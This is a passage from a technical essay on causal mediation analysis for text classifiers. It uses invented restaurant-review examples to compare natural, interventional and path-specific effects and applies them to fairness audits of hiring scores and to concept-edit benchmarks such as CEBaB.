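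An experiment that set only service and the verdict on food wouldn't detect it either. Suppose researchers set both at random, in all four combinations. The average scores would match those in the labelled data, and the researchers would correctly conclude that their controlled direct effects were sound, but the 3.3 could still be wrong. Robins and colleagues see this as a serious difference between the two kinds of effect. A trial of this sort can disprove an estimate of a controlled direct effect from observational data, but not a claim about a natural direct effect.

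### Bounds, sensitivity analysis and a susceptibility marker

One response is to calculate the range of effects that the data allow, instead of a single number. Robins and Richardson derived such bounds for binary variables. Applied to a score that runs from one to five stars, their formula gives a natural direct effect between 0 and 2.0 in the worked example. This range is not much help, because the total effect is 2.0.

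The range is so wide because it uses only the average score for each combination of service and food. The classifier's individual scores are also available, and they may vary little within a combination. If every review with good service scored within 0.3 stars of the average for good-service reviews with the same verdict on food, touchiness could change the 3.3 by at most 0.3, and the natural direct effect would lie between 0.9 and 1.5. This still assumes there are no ordinary confounders.

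Sensitivity analysis measures how badly an assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. If everyone had good service and gave the same verdict on food, the diners who would have given that verdict after bad service might score d stars more than diners in general. If d is the same for both verdicts, the natural direct effect is 1.2 + d. The effect would disappear if d were −1.2, which seems a large difference for a hidden trait to make to a score that already reflects the verdict on food. Andrews and Didelez wrote in 2020 that they knew of no published sensitivity analysis for this kind of failure, although several existed for ordinary confounding.

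They also simulated the knee example with 327,680 combinations of parameters they considered realistic. When the outcome was a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the formula was wrong by at most 0.04. However, in one of the worst cases the true natural direct effect was only −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, an error of almost 70%. The bounds in that case ran from −0.42 to 0.57. With a continuous outcome, errors reached about three standard deviations of the outcome's noise. The largest errors occurred when treatment, mediator and hidden trait interacted strongly.

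Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, ask when a natural effect is equivalent to an ordinary effect. They introduce a "susceptibility marker", a pre-treatment trait that determines what a person's mediator would be under one of the two treatment conditions. In one of their examples, the treatment is a vaccine, the mediator is infection, and the marker is whether a person is exposed and susceptible enough to be infected if unvaccinated.

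For diners, the marker might be pickiness. Diners who aren't picky must praise the food whatever the service, and picky diners must always withhold praise after bad service, though some may give it after good service. We can then tell from pickiness exactly whether a diner would praise the food after bad service. The natural direct effect becomes a weighted average of two controlled direct effects, neither of which combines two incompatible situations: one for picky diners with praise withheld, and one for the rest with praise given.

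To estimate it, the analyst must also assume, among other things, that picky and other diners score the same on average given the same service and verdict on food. The controlled effects are then 1.0 for the 60% who are picky and 1.5 for the other 40%, so the average is again 1.2. This assumption largely replaces cross-world independence, but an analyst who had measured pickiness could test it by comparing scores.

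Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings, and the conditions look doubtful for diners. They require that a picky diner never give praise after bad service, and that good service never make anyone harder to please. Evidence that attractive servers make bad food taste worse is a reason to doubt the second requirement. The reformulation is most useful for finding out what one would have to believe about diners, which is hard to see from a statement about independence across worlds.

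### Drawing the verdict at random

Another response is to estimate a different quantity, the interventional effect, for which we draw each person's mediator at random from a distribution instead of using their own value. For the interventional direct effect of service, we have 40% of diners, chosen at random, praise the food, and compare good service with bad. For the indirect effect, we keep service bad and raise the share who praise the food from 40% to 80%. Didelez and colleagues defined nearly the same effects in 2006, as Miles (2022) recounts in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*. Interventional effects became popular after VanderWeele and colleagues extended them in 2014 to cases where the treatment causes a confounder. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), among others, have since developed them further.

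In the worked example the results are again 1.2 and 0.6, but they no longer depend on cross-world independence, because a randomly drawn verdict is independent of everything about the diner. They can also still be estimated when service affects mood, provided the analyst has labels for mood. One could also run the experiment, for example by having a language model write reviews with a given quality of service and a randomly drawn verdict on food.

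The drawback of interventional effects is in how they can be interpreted. Nguyen and colleagues point out that they are not designed to add up to the total effect. Miles raises the more basic objection that an indirect effect should be zero if no individual has one, whereas interventional indirect effects can be nonzero even then.

For example, suppose there are two equally large groups of diners. Gourmets praise the food half the time regardless of service, and their praise adds two stars to the score. The other diners praise the food if and only if service is good, but their praise adds nothing to the score. Service has no effect through food on any review, because it doesn't change the gourmets' verdicts, and the other diners' verdicts don't change their scores. Yet good service raises the share of all diners who praise the food from 25% to 75%. If we assign verdicts at random in those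 proportions, this increase raises the gourmets' scores by an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1 star and leaves the other diners' scores unchanged. Since gourmets are half of all diners, the interventional indirect effect is 0.5 stars.

An analyst who could identify gourmets in advance could draw verdicts separately within each group and get an interventional indirect effect of zero. Miles proves that the problem remains when the groups can be distinguished only by a variable that the treatment affects, as it might affect mood. With a yes-or-no outcome, this effect can then come arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25 even though nobody has a mediated effect.

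VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this sort of case but expected it only in "extremely unusual settings", since the people whose mediator responds to treatment must be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Such complete separation does seem rare, but Miles shows that the interventional effect can have the wrong sign even without it. Partial separation is also quite plausible for reviews, as diners who care most about food may be both the least swayed by the waiter and the most likely to write about the food at length. The interventional effect would then exaggerate how much of the effect of service passes through food.

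The criticism no longer applies if cross-world independence holds, or if the concept and the mediator don't interact. A non-zero effect also shows that someone has a mediated effect if the concept causes no confounder and the mediator affects everyone's outcome. One can investigate whether the mediator affects every outcome by querying the classifier. If changing the verdict on food changes the score of every review one tries, a case like the gourmets becomes hard to believe, though the size of the effect could still be misleading.

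### Splitting service in two

Separable effects avoid cross-world quantities by splitting the treatment into two components, as a nicotine-free cigarette separates nicotine from the rest of the cigarette. One component must affect the outcome only through the mediator, and the other must not affect the mediator. The two always occur together in the existing data, but when these conditions hold and there are no confounders of the mediator and outcome, the mediation formula predicts what would happen if one occurred without the other.

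Robins and colleagues stress that a trial of the separate components could prove this prediction wrong. The effects can also still be identified when the treatment causes a confounder, as long as only one of the components causes it, and the formula depends on which one. But the components have to be real, since giving two copies of the treatment variable different names would satisfy the equations without establishing anything.

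Splitting service into the service a diner experiences and the service the review reports is more promising than splitting it into promptness and politeness. Experienced service affects the diner's verdict on the food. The diner has already reached that verdict when writing the review, so reported service affects the score through the words about the waiter. The two almost always agree in ordinary reviews, but an editor can separate them by rewriting only those words.

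The diner's mood is a problem for this split too. If a rude waiter makes the wording of the whole review negative, experienced service affects the score through a path that includes neither the verdict on food nor the description of the waiter. The split would then need a third component, or a definition of reported service that includes the tone of the whole review. This disagreement is still much easier to address than one about cross-world independence, because people can write and score the texts in question.

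### When some food labels are wrong

All these methods rely on the labels. Suppose a random 10% of food labels are wrong and the service labels are correct. After bad service, the share of reviews labelled as praising the food is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42 instead of 0.40. After good service, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 instead of 0.80.

The average scores change as well, because each group now contains some reviews that belong in the other. Take the reviews with good service whose label says that they don't praise the food. Correctly labelled reviews in this group are 18% of all reviews with good service and score 2.5, while wrongly labelled ones are 8% and score 4.5. Their average is (0.18 × 2.5 + 0.08 × 4.5) / 0.26 = 3.115. The same calculation for the other groups gives this table:

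| | Labelled as not praising the food | Labelled as praising it | Share labelled as praising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad service | 1.603 | 2.786 | 0.42 |
| Good service | 3.115 | 4.446 | 0.74 |

The overall averages are still 2.1 and 4.1, so the total effect is still 2.0. But the mediation formula now gives

natural direct effect = 0.58 × 3.115 + 0.42 × 4.446 − 2.1 = 1.57

natural indirect effect = 0.26 × 1.603 + 0.74 × 2.786 − 2.1 = 0.38

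The correct values are 1.20 and 0.60. With one label in ten wrong, the estimate of the direct effect is almost a third too high and the estimate of the indirect effect is more than a third too low.

This happens because reviews with the same food label can now differ in whether they praise the food. Among those labelled as not praising it, 31% do praise it if service was good, compared with 7% if service was bad. Comparing good-service and bad-service reviews with the same food label therefore doesn't hold food fixed, and the effect of the remaining difference in food is counted as a direct effect of service. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator*, cite earlier research that found errors in the same directions. If instead the food labels were correct and 10% of the service labels were wrong, all three estimates would fall,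 to 1.60 for the total effect, 0.91 for the natural direct effect and 0.56 for the natural indirect effect.

An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for the labelling errors, so it is worth carefully checking a sample of labels to estimate it. If the true share of praise after bad service is p, the labelled share is 0.1 + 0.8p, and setting this equal to 0.42 gives p = 0.4. Similar equations recover the star values.

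Without such a sample, Hochstedler Webb and Wells estimate the error rates from a variable related to how often labels are wrong. Their methods assume that the labels are better than chance, meaning that the shares of actual positives and actual negatives labelled correctly add up to more than one. For reviews, this variable might be the annotator's experience. Review length would be riskier, since it may also affect the classifier. For a continuous mediator, *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (Fulcher, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018) offers an estimator that tolerates random measurement error but requires that certain interactions be absent.

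However, labelling errors in text are probably not random. An annotator and the classifier can both mistake a sarcastic compliment to the chef for praise, which makes both the label and the score wrong. Such shared errors are especially likely if the labels come from a language model similar to the classifier. They can bias the estimates in either direction, and correcting for a 10% error rate as if the errors were random could make the estimates worse.

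## Path-specific effects and their use in judging discrimination

So far, we have treated the effect of a rude waiter on a diner's mood only as an obstacle to estimation, but we can also treat mood as a second mediator. Service can then affect the predicted stars directly, through mood alone, through food alone, or through mood and then food.

A path-specific effect is the part of a concept's effect that is carried by a chosen set of causal paths. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) define it as the concept's total effect in an altered causal model. In this model, variables respond to the concept's new value along the chosen paths and to its old value along all other paths. Natural direct and indirect effects are special cases.

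### How much of the effect goes through food?

Let service be 0 or 1 as before, but let mood and the verdict on food be grades instead of yes-or-no variables, and let all the equations be linear:

```
mood  = 0.5 × service + noise
food  = 0.2 × service + 0.6 × mood + noise
stars = 1.0 × service + 0.4 × mood + 1.5 × food + noise
```

The strengths are again invented. In a linear model without interactions, the effect along a route is the product of the strengths of its arrows.

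| Route | Calculation | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| service → stars | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| service → mood → stars | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| service → food → stars | 0.2 × 1.5 | 0.30 |
| service → mood → food → stars | 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.5 | 0.45 |
| All four routes | | 1.95 |

"The effect through food" can mean 0.75 stars or 0.30. The larger figure includes the 0.45 that arises because a diner in a bad mood enjoys the lobster less. The smaller figure counts only the effect of service on the verdict on food that doesn't pass through the diner's mood, perhaps because a slow waiter lets the food go cold. "The effect through mood" has the same ambiguity. Reporting 0.75 through food and 0.65 through mood would count the 0.45 from the shared route twice.

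To write these effects down, we need a counterfactual with a separate value of service for each route:

Y(a, M(b), F(c, M(d)))

Here M is mood and F is the verdict on food. The review describes service a, the diner writes in the mood that service b would produce, and the verdict on food responds to service c and to the mood that service d would produce. In the linear model, the average of this quantity is a constant plus 1.0a + 0.2b + 0.3c + 0.45d. The two effects through food are therefore

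E[Y(0, M(0), F(1, M(0)))] − E[Y(0, M(0), F(0, M(0)))] = 0.30

E[Y(0, M(0), F(1, M(1)))] − E[Y(0, M(0), F(0, M(0)))] = 0.75

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses the same graph for a trial of job-search workshops. The workshops may make unemployed people more confident, confidence may help them find work, and both may relieve depression. The effect through finding work is the counterpart of 0.75 if it includes the route through confidence, and of 0.30 if it doesn't.

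The two versions can have opposite signs. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether good prenatal care prevents preterm births by reducing preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Earlier analyses found that care increased the risk of preterm birth through preeclampsia. One possible reason is that care also persuades women to stop smoking, and withdrawal symptoms make preeclampsia worse. A doctor who wants to know whether treating preeclampsia helps would want an effect that excludes the route through smoking.

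### The recanting witness

The formula for 0.75 contains both M(0) for the wording of the review and M(1) for the verdict on food. Mood is therefore a recanting witness. Avin and colleagues explain the name by comparing such a variable to a witness whose story changes from one path to another.

In the graph, a variable is a recanting witness if a chosen route leads to it from the concept, and both a chosen route and an unchosen one lead from it to the outcome. Avin and colleagues prove that a path-specific effect with a recanting witness can't in general be recovered from data, even if researchers can run any experiment on the variables. If there is no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent, experiments are enough to recover the effect.

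An example shows what goes wrong. Suppose now that mood is either good or bad, and that diners praise the food exactly when their mood is good. Praise adds 0.9 stars if the rest of the wording is gloomy and 2.4 if it is cheerful. Cheerful wording without praise adds nothing. One third of diners are in a good mood after bad service, and two thirds after good service. Two quite different populations fit these facts:

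| Diner's mood | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Good whatever the service | 1/3 | 0 |
| Good only after good service | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Good only after bad service | 0 | 1/3 |
| Never good | 1/3 | 0 |

(The diners in the third row might enjoy having something to complain about.)

To find the effect through mood and then food, we set the verdict on food to what it would be in the diner's mood after good service, and the wording to what it would be in their mood after bad service. In population A, one third of diners start praising the food in gloomy reviews and gain 0.9 stars each, so the effect is 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 stars. In population B, two thirds of diners gain 0.9 stars in the same way, but the other third withdraw their praise from cheerful reviews and lose 2.4, so the effect is 2/3 × 0.9 − 1/3 × 2.4 = −0.2 stars. No experiment can distinguish the two populations, because we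 see each diner in only one of the two moods.

This problem doesn't arise in the linear model, because the wording and the verdict on food contribute separately to the score. We need only the average mood after each kind of service, and it doesn't matter which diners have which pair of moods. The problem also doesn't arise in a simulation with known equations.

Without linearity, mood is a recanting witness for the effects of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.75. It is not one for the effects of 1.00 and 0.30, because they keep mood at M(0) throughout, and it is not one for the effect of 0.65 through both mood routes together. The broader meaning of "through food" is therefore harder to estimate than the narrower one.

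In a medical example from Avin and colleagues, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Under the example's causal graph, researchers can find out what AZT would do to survival if painkiller use stayed as it would be without AZT. They can't answer the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through antibiotics, while headaches affect it only through painkillers.

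### Twenty-four ways to divide the total

With one mediator, there were two ways to divide the total effect into a direct and an indirect part. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* finds 24 ways to divide it with two mediators when one can affect the other. We can measure the effect along each of the four routes with each of the other three at its old or its new value, which gives eight versions of each effect and 32 in all. Of the 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 ways to pick one version for each route, only 24 always add up to the total effect. Each corresponds to an order in which we could switch the routes one at a time from bad service to good.

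In the linear model, all 24 orders of the four routes give the same four effects. With interactions, the effects can differ between orders, and multiplying the strengths of the arrows along a route no longer gives its effect. Three mediators would give eight routes and 40,320 orders.

One remedy is to average the 24 decompositions, though it is hard to say what experiment the averages correspond to. Another is to merge routes. If we group the 0.45 with mood, service has a direct effect of 1.00, an effect of 0.65 through mood and an effect of 0.30 through food alone. Grouping it with mood seems the better choice for reviews, because none of the three effects then has a recanting witness, whereas two of them do if we group it with food.

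All this assumes that mood affects the verdict on food and not the reverse. A good meal can surely improve a diner's mood too, so a more realistic model would need separate measurements of mood before and after the food arrives.

### Random twins and proxy variables

In 2023, Díaz proposed a way around recanting witnesses. When a formula includes both of a diner's moods, we replace one with the mood of someone drawn at random from similar diners who had the relevant service. This random draw is the "recanting twin". Unlike the interventional indirect effects that Miles criticized, the resulting effects are zero whenever a route carries no effect for anyone.

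They can still be misleading about size and sign. In the example with two populations, one third of the randomly drawn moods are good, so praise adds 0.9 + 1/3 × 1.5 = 1.4 stars on average. Good service raises the share of diners who praise the food by one third. The recanting-twin effect is therefore about 0.47 stars in both populations, although the correct values are 0.3 and −0.2.

Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, investigate how often this happens. They show that the twin effects equal the natural path-specific effects if the outcome is linear and the two mediators don't interact. The two also have the same sign if a route affects everyone in the same direction.

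Their simulations include cases that violate both conditions. When the second mediator was continuous, the two methods ranked the four routes differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings, depending on the types of the other variables. For the route through both mediators, they gave different signs in 18% to 37% of settings. The rankings differed more often when people's values of the first mediator under the two treatments had a strong negative correlation, as in population B. An analyst can't determine that correlation from the data, so one who uses recanting twins to decide which route matters most may not be able to tell when the answer is wrong.

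Proxy variables can help when mood is unmeasured. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) uses two imperfect indicators of the hidden variable to estimate the effect along the route that avoids it (the counterpart of the 0.30). One indicator may depend on service, but once we know the diner's mood and the service, it must be unrelated to the verdict on food and to the score. The other may affect the score but must depend on mood alone. Both must also be informative enough, so if mood has five grades, each generally needs at least five values.

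Such indicators are hard to find for restaurant reviews. The size of the tip reflects mood but probably also the food, and exclamation marks depend on what the diner is exclaiming about. Bai and colleagues instead use proxies for a hidden confounder, and their method requires data on the recanting witness. Both methods still assume a form of cross-world independence, and neither recovers the 0.45 for the route through mood and then food.

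### Which paths may gender take?

The most developed use of path-specific effects is in judging discrimination. Suppose a program scores job applicants. Gender might affect the score directly, through education, or through a proxy such as the applicant's first name. Many people would accept a difference that arises from education but not one that arises from the name, and the total effect combines the two.

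*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) cites a 1996 US court ruling. According to the ruling, the central question is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser interpret this as the natural direct effect of gender, with qualifications as the mediator. They generalize this by defining discrimination as an effect along any disallowed path. Which paths to disallow depends on the job. For example, a fitness test that more men than women pass may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting.

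Comparing hiring rates isn't enough to judge discrimination. In an invented example, a criminal conviction lowers an applicant's chance of being hired, yet the employer hires 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without. The rates are close because nearly all the applicants with convictions are men, and this employer prefers men. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without.

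To remove a disallowed effect, Nabi and Shpitser consider the probability distributions in which that effect is zero, or within limits the analyst chooses, and look for the one closest to the data. They call this a "fair world". New applicants still come from the unfair world, which *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes as a key difficulty for the method. Nabi and Shpitser therefore map each new applicant into the fair world before making a prediction. If the data don't determine the disallowed effect, perhaps because of a recanting witness, they prefer no correction to one that preserves discrimination.

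In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) find it tedious to judge every path, so they label variables as resolving variables or proxies instead. A resolving variable is one that gender influences in a way we accept. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap isn't evidence of discrimination. A proxy is a variable, such as a name, that we think should not influence the decision.

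These labels allow two defaults. The skeptical viewpoint, as Kilbertus and colleagues call it, forbids every path that doesn't pass through a resolving variable, while the benevolent viewpoint permits every path that doesn't pass through a proxy. The choice matters for variables that nobody has labeled. If gaps in employment are unlabeled, for example, a skeptic forbids the effect of gender through them and a benevolent analyst allows it.

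Leaving a proxy out of the program's inputs may not remove its influence. Suppose referees write letters that are 2 points weaker on average for applicants with women's names, and the program adds 1.5 points to the score for each point in the letter. A woman's name then lowers an applicant's score by 3 points on average, even if the program never sees the name. Kilbertus and colleagues would let the program see the name and add 3 points to the scores of applicants with women's names to cancel the effect.

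Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) corrects each applicant's data along the forbidden paths without changing the model's parameters. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the calculation for linear models. If being a woman lowers an applicant's score by 3 points directly and 2 through her name but raises it by 4 through education, and we forbid the first two effects, we add 5 points to each woman's score. The total effect of being a woman goes from −1 to +4, all of it through education, so the correction widens the overall gap between men and women. In a nonlinear model, the analyst must also infer the noise terms that make each applicant different from others with the same characteristics.

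Plečko and Bareinboim connect the paths to US employment law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group, but employers may defend it as a business necessity if it is relevant to the job. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) splits a disparity into the parts due to each causal mechanism and treats only those that business necessity doesn't cover as discriminatory.

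*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds an intermediate category. Suppose women have a 49% chance of doing well in a job and men a 51% chance because of differences in education. An employer who hires everyone with a chance above 50% turns a gap of 2 percentage points into one of 100. Under "strong" business necessity, the whole effect through education is acceptable. Under "weak" business necessity, the employer may use education to predict performance, but may not widen the gap when turning the prediction into a decision. The distinction is useful for classifiers, which often output a label instead of a probability.

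### Résumé scores from language models

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) applies this approach to language models. It uses US population statistics to create 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, and has models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Newer models have since overtaken these two. The paper counts education and years of experience as legitimate qualifications, and name and home state as proxies. Because qualifications and proxies may affect each other, it averages the results of changing the qualifications first and changing the proxies first.

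They examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute (gender or race). In 53 of them, the attribute affected scores through both qualifications and proxies. In six, the direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled, so an audit of the total effect would have found nothing. Adding a photograph to the résumé noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

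Of the 80 cases without photographs, 49 showed a direct effect, although the résumés didn't state the applicant's gender or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred these attributes from other information, such as names, and used them. This is plausible, but name is on their list of mediators, so an effect that depends on it should count as an effect through a proxy.

A likely explanation is that they merged the categories of variables with many values to make the estimates more stable. If they did this with first names, two names in the same group could still suggest different genders, and the method would count the resulting difference in scores as direct. Errors in food labels exaggerated the direct effect of service in the same way. The results are good evidence that names and other clues affect the scores, but weaker evidence of how much of the effect is direct.

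### Can a path be permitted?

To use any of these methods, someone must decide which paths are acceptable. The main objection is that a seemingly legitimate mediator may itself result from discrimination. Women may have fewer years of experience because earlier employers refused to hire them. At Berkeley, women may have chosen certain departments because they had been discouraged from applying to others. If we permit the path through such a variable, we treat scores as fair even when past discrimination has lowered them.

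*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a US health care program that chose patients for extra care, using their predicted medical costs as a measure of how sick they were. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, and correcting the bias would have raised this to 46.5%. An auditor who regarded past medical spending as a legitimate mediator could easily have approved of the program.

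The mediator can also be something the judged model writes. In *Thought Branches* (2025), a language model reasoned in writing before deciding whether a candidate was suitable for an IT job. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that most strongly favoured rejection. On average across eight résumés, the presence or absence of 16 kinds of sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between a Black woman and a white man. This is a rough estimate from a regression, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the résumés. If the model calls one of two candidates with the same résumé overqualified more often than the other, that judgement is part of the discrimination, although an analyst could easily permit a path through it because it sounds like a judgement about qualifications.

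One reply is that an employer is responsible for its own decisions, not for everything that happened to applicants before they applied. If experience makes people better at the job, an employer has a reason to value it however they got it. This is a reasonable defence of the employer and close to what business necessity means in law, but it doesn't show that the resulting gap is fair to the applicants. Someone deciding whether to fund training for women might rightly count the path through experience as harmful, even if a court permits the employer to consider experience when hiring.

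The defence also requires that the mediator actually be relevant. Medical spending was a poor measure of sickness, so the health program fails this test whatever one thinks about responsibility for past discrimination.

Another reply is that the labels are meant to be open to dispute. Kilbertus and colleagues describe them as judgements that depend on context, and Yu and colleagues say that whether a path is fair is a normative question. If an audit reports the effect through experience separately, a reader who rejects the auditor's label can add that effect to the discriminatory total. This reply seems right, and it is a good reason to publish the separate effects instead of a single figure for discrimination.

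Sometimes relabelling isn't enough, because a single mediator has both acceptable and unacceptable causes. Some women may have less experience because employers rejected them, and others because they studied for longer. The analyst would then have to add past discrimination to the graph as a separate variable and find data on it, which few employers have.

Suppose that past discrimination both reduces experience and leaves visible gaps in a résumé. If we forbid every path through past discrimination, we need only their combined effect, which has no recanting witness, like the effect of 0.65 stars through mood. But if we forbid the path through gaps and permit the one through experience, past discrimination becomes a recanting witness. Outside special cases such as linear models, we then can't tell from the data how much of the score to correct.

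It is also unclear what it means to change someone's gender or race while leaving the rest of the causal model alone. Kilbertus and colleagues note that such interventions are hard even to conceptualize, and prefer to intervene on proxies. Changing the name on a résumé is a clear experiment, and employers' responses to otherwise identical résumés can provide strong evidence of discrimination. But that experiment holds education and experience fixed, so it can't measure how much of a gap goes through them.

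## What the causal concept effect and its benchmark edits measure

In work on text classifiers, people edit one concept in a review and leave the rest alone, much like changing only the name on a résumé. Researchers test concept-based explanations against such edits and usually call the result a causal concept effect. Its formula looks like the one for a total effect, but one-concept edits can't produce the total effect of 2.0 stars in the restaurant example.

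### Drawing all the concepts, then changing one

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect (CaCE) of a yes-or-no concept C₀ on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C₀ = 0)]

What this means depends on their model of where images come from. When they set C₀ to a value a, the model has three steps:

```
(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(noise)
C₀ = a
image = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, other noise)
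```

The first step samples all the concepts jointly, the second overwrites one of them, and the third makes an image from the result. The other concepts keep their original values because no step recomputes them after the overwrite. If the model had an arrow from service to food, it would need a separate equation for food and would apply it after changing service.

In the restaurant example, the first step produces praise for the food in 60% of cases, and overwriting service doesn't change that share. The CaCE is therefore 1.3, as it was in the story of the capable manager. With a separate equation for food, the same formula gives 2.0.

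In Goyal and colleagues' model, 1.3 is both the total effect and a direct effect, because no concept can influence another. Concepts can be correlated only through shared noise. This assumption fits the manager's story, but not the one in which a rude waiter spoils the diner's opinion of the food.

Goyal and colleagues say that their equations assume one can change a concept while leaving all others the same, and that this might fail if some concepts are mutually exclusive. The assumption holds in their controlled experiments, where they recoloured bars, for example, and pasted a cut-out object at a fixed size and position into photographs of bathrooms and showers. These edits change nothing else in the picture, so the total and direct effects are equal.

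The example of a doctor classifier in "Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)" is less clear. The ideal way to find the effect of being male, according to the paper, is to replace the male doctors in an image with female doctors dressed and positioned in the same way. If gender influences how doctors dress, this comparison leaves out that influence.

The distinction also matters for judging other methods. One of Goyal and colleagues' baselines subtracts the average prediction without the concept from the average with it. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical ones were red, this baseline put the effect of colour at 1.00, although the true effect was 0.58. In the restaurant example, it gives 2.0, which is too high in the manager's story but correct if service changes the verdict on food.

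### CEBaB's definition and its edits

For their benchmark CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues define an effect for a single review, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE):

ICaCE = E[f(review) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(original review)

Here c′ is the new value of the concept, and u is the state of the world that led to the original review. Fixing u keeps the diner and the background circumstances the same, but the diner's verdict on the food can still change if service influences it. For a diner who praises the food only after good service, the ICaCE of improving the service is therefore the total effect, 3.0 stars.

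Abraham and colleagues built the benchmark from 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to make one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or absent while keeping everything else constant. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five crowdworkers then labelled each text for each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The benchmark compares pairs of texts that come from the same original and differ in their label for only one aspect.

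In 99% of edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the editor's goal. But the labels are only a coarse check on whether anything else changed. "Excellent lobster" and "decent lobster" would both count as positive, so an editor could weaken the praise for the food without affecting its label. Some edits also changed much more than one aspect. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" became "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" This edit is labeled as removing a negative opinion about ambiance, but the rating went from one star to five.

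The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect went from negative to positive.

| | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT responds much more strongly than people do to service and ambiance, possibly because it uses good service as a signal of other good things that tend to accompany it, such as good food. A classifier trained on correlated concepts could easily learn this, and edits to service would then show an inflated effect even though the food stayed the same.

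But other benchmark figures count against this. When editors removed a complaint about service, human ratings rose by 0.91 stars and BERT's by 0.89. When they removed praise for service, human ratings fell by 0.53 and BERT's by 0.45. If BERT used service as a stand-in for other concepts, its ratings should probably have changed more than the human ratings after these edits too. The gap may partly reflect differences in which reviews were averaged, since the human averages cover the whole dataset and the BERT averages may not. A better test would be to retrain BERT on reviews in which the four aspects are uncorrelated and see whether the 1.42 falls.

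### What one-concept edits estimate

Suppose an editor takes a review written after bad service and makes the service good without changing the verdict on food. That verdict is still F(0), the one the diner gave after bad service, so the classifier's score goes from Y(0, F(0)) to Y(1, F(0)). The average change is the natural direct effect, 1.2 stars.

An edit that makes good service bad keeps F(1) instead, and 80% of these reviews praise the food:

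E[Y(0, F(1)) − Y(1, F(1))] = −(0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.5) = −1.4

This is the natural direct effect of making service worse. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) would call the 1.4 a "total direct effect" of good service. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for images. It changes one variable, leaves the mediators at their observed values and, following Pearl, calls the result the direct effect.

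If equal numbers of edits go in each direction, the average size is 1.3, the same as the CaCE from Goyal and colleagues' equations. If 90% of edits start from good service, the average is 1.38. CEBaB pools the two directions by reversing the sign of one, so you can't tell from its published averages whether improving the service has a smaller effect than making it worse.

No mixture of edits gives 2.0, because each edit changes the score by an average of 1.0 or 1.5, depending on the verdict on food. The difference is largest for the diner whose praise depends on service. The ICaCE for this diner is 3.0, but an edit would change the score by 1.0 if the original described bad service and by 1.5 if it described good service.

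Edits do have a major advantage over the mediation formula. The original review shows what this diner thought of the food after the service they actually had, and the editor supplies the mixed review that the diner would never have written. We therefore don't need cross-world independence to fill in the missing score from other diners' reviews. We need some assumptions about the editor and the originals instead:

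- **The edited review must be realistic for that diner.** A touchy diner might write an unusually warm review after good service, but the editor has no way of knowing this.
- **The editor must treat other consequences of service consistently.** In the linear example with mood, the direct effect was 1.00 star and the route through mood and the wording of the review added 0.20. An editor who replaces the rude waiter but leaves the gloomy tone gets 1.00, and one who also brightens the tone appropriately gets 1.20.
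- **The originals must represent the diners we care about.** In the story of the manager, edits that improve service still give 1.2, because bad service is more common in restaurants with bad food. That is correct for diners who had bad service, but the average for all diners is 1.3.

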